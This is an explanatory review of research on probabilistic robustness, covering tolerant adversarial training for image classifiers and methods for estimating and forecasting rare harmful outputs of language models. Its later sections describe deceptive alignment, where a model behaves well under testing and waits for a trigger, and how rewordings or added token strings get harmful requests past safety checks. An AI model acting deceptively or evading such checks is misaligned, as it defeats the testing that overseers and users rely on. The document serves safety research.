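At ρ = 1%, their method scored 6.2 points higher than PGD training and 5.7 points higher than their best baseline, another form of adversarial training. But at least 87.8% of the test images passed at ρ = 1% even though PGD found an adversarial example for them. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, their network scored 91.74% at ρ = 1% and 3.11% under PGD.

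Robey and colleagues report using 100 random perturbations per image to measure probabilistic accuracy on MNIST, and presumably did the same on CIFAR-10. An image then passes at ρ = 1% if the network makes at most one error in 100 draws. This is a blurry test for a single image:

| True failure probability | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 3% | 19% |
| 5% | 4% |

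If an image passes with one error in 100 draws, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is 4.7%, so passing does not establish that it meets the 1% tolerance. Even with no errors in 100 draws, the bound is about 3% by the 3/n rule, so tolerances much below 1% would require far more draws or a rare-event estimator. The comparison between methods is more reliable, because sampling noise in a total over 10,000 images has a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point.

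### Why a small tolerance helps so much in theory

Robey and colleagues also derived how much a tolerance can help in a simple model. The data come from two classes, each with a Gaussian distribution that has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. One class is centred at μ and the other at −μ. The classifier is linear, and the perturbations are drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, which is smaller than the length of μ.

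A linear classifier fails on the part of the ball beyond its decision boundary, which is a cap. To keep this cap to a share ρ of the ball, the centre must be far enough from the boundary. At ρ = 0 the required distance is ε. For any positive ρ up to one half, it is approximately

$$v_\rho \;\approx\; \frac{\epsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt d},$$

where d is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The √d appears because a random point in a high-dimensional ball is usually about ε from the centre in total, but only about ε/√d in any one direction.

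If the two classes are equally common, a share Φ(v_ρ − ‖μ‖) of inputs are misclassified or too close to the boundary. With ‖μ‖ = 2, ε = 1 and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, this gives:

| Requirement | Distance needed | Inputs that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without perturbation | 0 | 2.3% |
| ρ = 1% | 0.04 | 2.5% |
| ρ = one in a million | 0.09 | 2.8% |
| ρ = one in a trillion | 0.13 | 3.1% |
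| ρ = 0 | 1 | 15.9% |

The theorem is that for any fixed positive ρ, the gap between the best robust error and the best clean error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. At ρ = 0 the gap does not shrink. Robey and colleagues prove the same for linear regression.

This gap comes with a loss of clean accuracy only when one class is rarer than the other, because the best worst-case boundary then moves towards the rarer class. When the classes are equally common, the boundary halfway between them is best for every row of the table. If one class makes up 10% of the data, the formulas give a clean error of 1.2% for the best ordinary classifier and 1.9% for the best worst-case one. At ρ = 1%, the clean error stays at about 1.2%.

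### How many training examples it takes

A second theorem requires a number of training examples that grows with the VC dimension of the set of classifiers being considered. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which these classifiers can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers.

Robey and colleagues construct a set of classifiers for which a tolerance makes learning easier. They take m non-overlapping balls and define one classifier for each possible choice of balls. Each classifier is wrong only in tiny regions inside its chosen balls. Under a worst-case loss, it fails on exactly those balls, so every pattern of failures occurs and the VC dimension is at least m. If the tolerance is larger than the tiny regions, every classifier counts as correct on every ball and the VC dimension is 1.

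The number of balls, m, is about log₂(1/ρ), where ρ is the smallest tolerance that still helps. For a tolerance of one in a million, m is 21, so worst-case learning needs very roughly 20 times as many examples. Robey and colleagues describe this kind of advantage as exponential, but it grows only with the logarithm of 1/ρ. The saving also comes from not having to distinguish between classifiers that an attacker could easily tell apart.

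The theorem shows only that such a set of classifiers exists. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) shows that, when the sets of perturbations can be arbitrary, for every tolerance there are sets of classifiers with a VC dimension of at most 1 under the ordinary loss but an arbitrarily large one under the tolerant loss. A finite VC dimension therefore does not guarantee that a learner restricted to such a set can find a classifier that is robust to most perturbations. Whether a tolerance reduces the number of training examples needed depends on the problem.

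### Is worst-case training too cautious?

Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training overcompensates for rare events because it does not distinguish between likely and unlikely perturbations. They cite evidence that adversarial examples occupy regions of small volume, and they point to other fields that relaxed worst-case requirements. Control engineers often design systems to meet a constraint with high probability, and the simplex method, a standard optimisation algorithm, is slow on rare contrived problems but fast on slightly perturbed versions of them.

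When perturbations are random, the accuracy figures support training against most of them instead of all. PGD training raised the error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 5.6% to 15.6%, a large increase in exchange for protection against inputs that random noise almost never produces.

But an attacker looks for exactly those points, so the analogy with control and the simplex method works only if nobody chooses the inputs to cause trouble. A stricter tolerance hardly helps. In the Gaussian example, an input that just meets a tolerance of one in a trillion has an error at a distance of 0.13, well within the distance of 1 that the attacker may move it.

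Robey and colleagues found that accuracy under PGD rises as the training value of ρ falls, which suggests that their method can provide some worst-case robustness, but results from PRBench, the benchmark of 229 trained models, cast doubt on this. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with CVaR on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy was 41.79% under 10-step PGD and 33.45% under 20-step PGD, but zero under AutoAttack and another attack with a different loss function. The PGD results therefore probably reflect gradient masking.

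### Does adversarial training lower the failure probability too?

PRBench covers 13 training methods and seven datasets. Its main conclusion is that adversarial training reduces the failure probability as a side effect, usually by more than methods designed to reduce it. Zhang and colleagues suggest there may be little practical need for these specialised methods.

This conclusion depends on PRBench leaving out images that the network misclassifies before any perturbation. Zhang and colleagues justify this by arguing that being consistently wrong is not robustness. But the score used by Robey and colleagues gives no credit for consistently wrong answers, because it compares each answer with the true label. Leaving those images out hides how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses.

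Multiplying PRBench's scores by clean accuracy gives approximate figures for all test images. They may be slightly too low, since noise occasionally corrects a wrong answer. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | ρ = 1% at 8/255, PRBench | ρ = 1% at 8/255, all images | Average at radius 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
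| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 84.8% | 82.4% |

AT-PR, a hybrid method, runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it.

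At 8/255, PGD training does better than noise training in PRBench's own column, which counts only correctly classified images, but about seven points worse when all images are counted. It classifies fewer images correctly, but protects those very well. At a radius of 0.12, or about 31 grey levels, PGD training is well ahead of uniform-noise training by either count. So its advantage under random noise appears mainly when the noise is much larger than the perturbations used in training.

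The type of noise used in training also matters. A network trained on Gaussian noise had 93.32% clean accuracy. Averaged over all images, its accuracy under uniform noise was 92.8% at radius 8/255 and 79.6% at radius 0.12, compared with 83.5% and 79.5% for the PGD network. Under Gaussian noise of radius 0.12, the PGD network did better, with 76.7% accuracy to the other network's 65.8%.

These results also raise doubts about CVaR. Training on one uniform perturbation per image gave 89.4% at ρ = 1%, slightly more than the 88.55% that Robey and colleagues reported for CVaR, while PRBench's own CVaR network reached only 83.2%. Robey and colleagues' noise-trained baseline, which reached 79.19%, may therefore have been weak. In PRBench, CVaR also took 61 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD and 3 for uniform noise, although Robey and colleagues had described it as taking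 much less computation than adversarial training.

Adversarial training also generalises less well from training images to test images in PRBench. Under uniform noise at 8/255, the PGD network's average accuracy was 11.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 4.8 points lower for the noise-trained network. These differences must include images that the network misclassifies without noise, because the PGD network scored 99.63% on the other test images.

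### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

In September 2026, a team with some of the same members proposed changing adversarial training to lower the failure probability. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial examples as the overlap of two probability distributions, one favouring images close to the original and the other images with a high loss. Pushing these distributions apart should make adversarial examples rarer.

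They prove a lower bound on the chance of a correct answer that depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Written out, the bound is equivalent to

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{\ell_{\min}},$$

where the average is over Gaussian noise around the image and ℓ_min is the lowest loss at any misclassified point, which is at least 0.69. This is Markov's inequality. For example, an average loss of 0.07 limits the failure probability to about 10%. With ℓ_min fixed, as the method assumes, optimising the bound amounts to ordinary training on Gaussian noise.

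The practical algorithm produces adversarial examples by taking noisy steps that raise the loss while staying near the original image, then gives examples with a high loss less weight. Exact weights would cancel the effect of the attack, leaving the equivalent of training on random noise. But Zhang and colleagues found that strong weighting would drive the weights of hard examples almost to zero, so they use a much weaker version. With their suggested setting, a difference of 5 in the loss changes the weight by only 0.5%. They show that with large batches, the method minimises a soft maximum of the loss, which lies between the average and the worst case.

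These are some of their results, with accuracy under noise at two scales:

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Noise, 0.1 | Noise, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | New method | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 49.55% | 24.04% | 92.06% | 58.99% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | New method | 49.95% | 17.26% | 92.28% | 67.12% |

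The noise scores are higher than clean accuracy, so they must leave out images that the network misclassifies without noise. On CIFAR-10, the new method scores 0.3 points higher than PGD training at a noise scale of 0.1 and 3.6 points higher at 0.2, but its accuracy under PGD is 13.3 points lower. When all images are counted, its advantage at 0.2 is 3.3 points. A scale of 0.2 is 51 of 255 grey levels, more than six times the usual 8.

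The weights derived from the theory may not explain these gains. Removing them lowered the score at 0.2 by 0.8 points for the CIFAR-10 network in the table and by 3.1 points for the CIFAR-100 one, but made almost no difference for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The comparison also includes no network trained on random noise, although the theory leads to such training and such training did well in PRBench.

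### Blur and brightness in medical images

Uniform and Gaussian noise are easy to sample, but real images often change in other ways. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) tests two networks on PathMNIST, which contains 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. It applies PRBench's evaluation protocol to six natural kinds of corruption, such as blur and changes in brightness.

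The ResNet-18 had 90.68% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 40.20% under motion blur and 66.03% under defocus. Changes in brightness reduced it to 62.84% in one direction and 76.83% in the other. The larger ResNet-50 did better under defocus (72.32%) but about the same under motion blur (40.74%).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that failure probability is a more practical measure than worst-case robustness for medical images. Their results show that a single figure for random noise would miss serious weaknesses. But they ran no worst-case attack and tested no adversarially trained network, so the study cannot show which kind of training would help. That may depend on the corruption, as it did for blur and brightness in CTBench.

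## Rare failures of language models

The ball of nearby inputs has no good counterpart for text. A language model reads its prompt as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. The smallest change is to replace, add or remove one token. Adding or removing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a request can keep its meaning even when every word is changed. There are also too many neighbours to check. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, a 20-token prompt has almost a million neighbours that differ in one token and about 440 billion that differ in two.

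Harmful failures may not lie near any prompt that a tester would start from. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Some researchers therefore ask how likely a model M is to fail on an input drawn from a stated distribution D:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big].$$

Here C is a test that returns 1 if the output is harmful. This is a failure probability like those for images, except that D describes whole prompts instead of noise around one input.

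### Estimating a one-in-a-billion output

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways to estimate the probability of a rare output when it is too small for plain sampling. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and counted it as a failure when the model output one chosen token. The models always output the token with the highest logit, so the only randomness was in the prompt.

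Wu and Hilton drew prompts from eight distributions that generate each token independently. One produces hexadecimal characters, another random English words, and a third "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to about the computation needed to run the model 65,536 times. In 65,536 random samples, even the most common target would appear less than once on average.

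**Importance sampling** works as it does for images: it draws prompts from a new distribution that makes the target output more likely, then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose a prompt has eight random hexadecimal characters, and the model outputs the target only if all eight are "a". The probability is 1/16⁸, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. If each character is "a" half the time under the new distribution, one prompt in 256 succeeds on average, and each success has a weight of (1/8)⁸. A sample of 65,536 prompts would contain about 256 successes, enough to estimate the probability to within about 6%.

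One version of the method bases the new distribution on gradients, which it uses to measure how much each token at each position raises the target's logit on average. Because it treats positions separately, it does badly when the target depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same. Another version uses a Markov chain that changes one token at a time and visits prompts with a high target logit more often.

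**Activation extrapolation** fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target, so it doesn't need to find a prompt that does. In the better of two versions, Wu and Hilton recorded the activations just before the logits and split each one into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target. They then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

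The artificial activations are realistic only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Suppose the target appears only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme in one prompt out of 1,000. The method would estimate a probability of about one in a million, even if the two extremes never occur together in a real prompt.

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did the work, reports in its summary *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* that both importance-sampling methods did better than activation extrapolation. The position-by-position version was better on smaller models, and the Markov chain version was better on larger ones.

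This ranking partly depends on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their loss was r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high gives 1.4, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. To avoid infinite losses, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice.

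In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the benchmark with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets because it found no prompt that produced them. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. They also applied multi-level splitting to the activations. When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When the loss penalised underestimates much more, activation extrapolation beat splitting because its errors were usually overestimates.

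### Estimates without a failing input

Wu and Hilton are interested in these estimates because adversarial training leaves in place any failures that nobody finds. For language models, a *red team* of people or programs looks for prompts that cause harmful behaviour, and developers train the model on those prompts. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may try prompts the red team never considered, and attackers may search harder than the red team did. A model with harmful aims might also behave well whenever it detects signs of a test, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

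One proposal is to treat the red team's search as a distribution of prompts and estimate the probability that a prompt drawn from it makes the model fail, even if that probability is one in a trillion. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this would be essentially adversarial training, because importance sampling has to find prompts that cause failures. Activation extrapolation could lower the probability of failures that nobody has an example of.

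In principle, it is possible to estimate the probability of an output without finding an input that produces it. For example, the cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, but if we treat the output as random, its probability is 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

Like certified defences, these methods don't need a failing input, but they provide a best guess instead of a bound. For example, the Alignment Research Center proposes a method that resembles interval bound propagation but passes an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer, instead of an interval. Both methods lose track of how signals depend on each other. This can only widen the bounds in interval bound propagation, so a proof stays valid, but it can make a probability estimate too high or too low.

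Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always agree, but a method that treats them as independent coin flips would estimate a 50% chance of agreement. If agreement counted as failure, the method would estimate half the true failure probability.

The center calls the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, partly for this reason, and hopes to replace it with one that models the whole network at once. It accepts that accurate estimation, like exact verification, is NP-hard in general. It aims only for estimates good enough to detect a model that sometimes causes harm deliberately.

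So far, the best evidence for this approach comes from untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tracked means, correlations and higher-order statistics through fully connected networks with random weights. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities near 2 in a million with a relative error below 30%. Plain sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than guessing zero. But the method's accuracy depends on random weights, and training makes the weights non-random. Wu and colleagues describe trained networks as a key open challenge.

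### Many answers to one prompt

Deployed chatbots usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can get a safe answer one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this second source of randomness. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, first taking the single answer made of the most likely tokens and then 10,000 random answers. These are the shares of requests with at least one harmful answer:

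| Model | Most likely tokens | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes add up over so many answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. The lowest figures in the table show that the judge's error rate was usually lower, but some of the increase may still come from its errors.

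Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by making an unsafe version of each model. They took the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples and added it to the activations while the model was writing, which made harmful answers more common. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This importance sampling matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Much smaller estimates are harder to trust, because 10,000 ordinary answers are too few to confirm them. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give, the estimate will usually be too low.

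Other recent methods avoid building an unsafe model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut a text at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the result so that unusual texts become more common. They tested this on a model that writes children's stories, where the rare event was a story that is hard to read. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but periodically move more of the samples to unfinished answers that look likely to end in the rare event. This is close to multi-level splitting, with the score taken from the model's internal signals.

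### When the distribution changes

A language model's failures can be concentrated in very few inputs, so a low estimate of its failure probability may not hold when the input distribution changes. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on mathematics questions made from templates with names and numbers filled in. The names in the failed questions were spread roughly evenly, but for some of the number slots, a few values accounted for a large share of the failures. If a model fails on a tenth of the questions that contain one particular number and on no others, and that number appears in one question out of 1,000, the overall failure probability is 1 in 10,000. A user whose questions always contain that number would still get a wrong answer one time in ten.

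Angell and colleagues found even larger differences between wordings of the same request. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. An attacker would need only a few dozen attempts to find such a wording.

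The Alignment Research Center proposes using a distribution wide enough to include every prompt the model might receive. But such a distribution gives each prompt very little probability. If one particular sequence of 20 tokens triggers the failure, a uniform distribution over a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens produces it about once in 10⁹⁴ draws. An attacker who knows the sequence can trigger the failure every time, yet an estimate would have to be extremely precise to distinguish this probability from zero.

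A narrower distribution works better if it reflects how attackers search, but it can miss the trigger. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this problem for deceptive alignment, where a model could wait for an event that it expects and the testers do not, such as the solution of a particular cryptographic puzzle. An estimate based on the testers' prompts might not detect this risk. The center hopes eventually to use everything the model knows about its future inputs, but has no method for this yet.

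These estimates therefore complement adversarial training mainly when prompts come from a process someone can describe, rather than from an attacker who chooses them freely.

### Forecasting from a small test

Even without a change in distribution, a test can miss failures because it is too small. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%, but a test with 1,000 prompts would find one only about 1% of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the small test to the larger deployment:

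1. For each test prompt, measure the probability p of a harmful answer, even if it is tiny.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest values and convert each p into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Fit a straight line to these scores against the logarithm of n, where a prompt with that score or higher occurs about once in n prompts.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. It means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst prompt's failure probability by a constant factor. If the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent falls to three quarters of its size with each tenfold increase. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 3 in 100,000,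 and the worst in a million about 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before fine-tuning. Another model wrote prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of the tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes a single run of the model. They compared their forecasts with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all test prompts. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

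| Quantity forecast | Average error, Jones and colleagues | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, although 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecasts tended to err on the side of caution: they were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

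A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, closer to real use, sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and counted how many contained a relevant keyword. The average error for the worst prompt was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The method also worked when Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as seeking power. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average.

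None of these tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while deployed models answer billions of prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue but lacked the resources to check. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution and left out attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Angell and colleagues later used their own estimates to predict the worst case on unseen prompts, with good results. But their deployment set was only about twice as large as their test set, and since they split the rewordings at random, both sets probably contained versions of the same requests.

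### Training on embeddings and filtering prompts

Adversarial training of a language model can use an epsilon-ball around the model's internal values instead of its input text. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and these numbers can change by any amount. Developers can therefore run PGD on the embeddings, or on activations in later layers, and train the model to behave well at the points PGD finds. Like activation extrapolation, this method has the advantage of not requiring a prompt that causes the failure, as the Alignment Research Center notes.

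As with images, such training proves nothing about the points the attack missed. Most points in the ball also don't correspond to any text, so the model may give up some usefulness to defend against inputs nobody can type. Even a proof for the whole ball would cover only prompts whose embeddings all lie inside it, and a reworded request usually lies far outside.

Many attacks try to get a harmful request past a safety check by adding a string of odd-looking tokens. A certified filter can guard against up to 20 added tokens at the end of a prompt by checking the full prompt and the 20 shorter versions made by deleting the last token, the last two, and so on. It blocks the prompt if any version looks harmful. One of these versions is the original request, so if the checker recognises that request as harmful, no added ending of up to 20 tokens can get it through.

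This is a worst-case guarantee, but each extra check raises the chance of blocking a harmless prompt. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The true figure should be lower, because the versions are so similar. Protecting against tokens added anywhere takes far more checks, since a 100-token prompt with up to three added tokens has 166,751 versions.

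The guarantee also applies only if the checker already recognises the original request. It doesn't cover rewordings like those of Angell and colleagues, which replace the words of the request rather than adding to them. Randomised smoothing can be adapted to text by taking a vote over copies with randomly deleted tokens, but it too covers only changes to a limited number of tokens, not every prompt with the same meaning.
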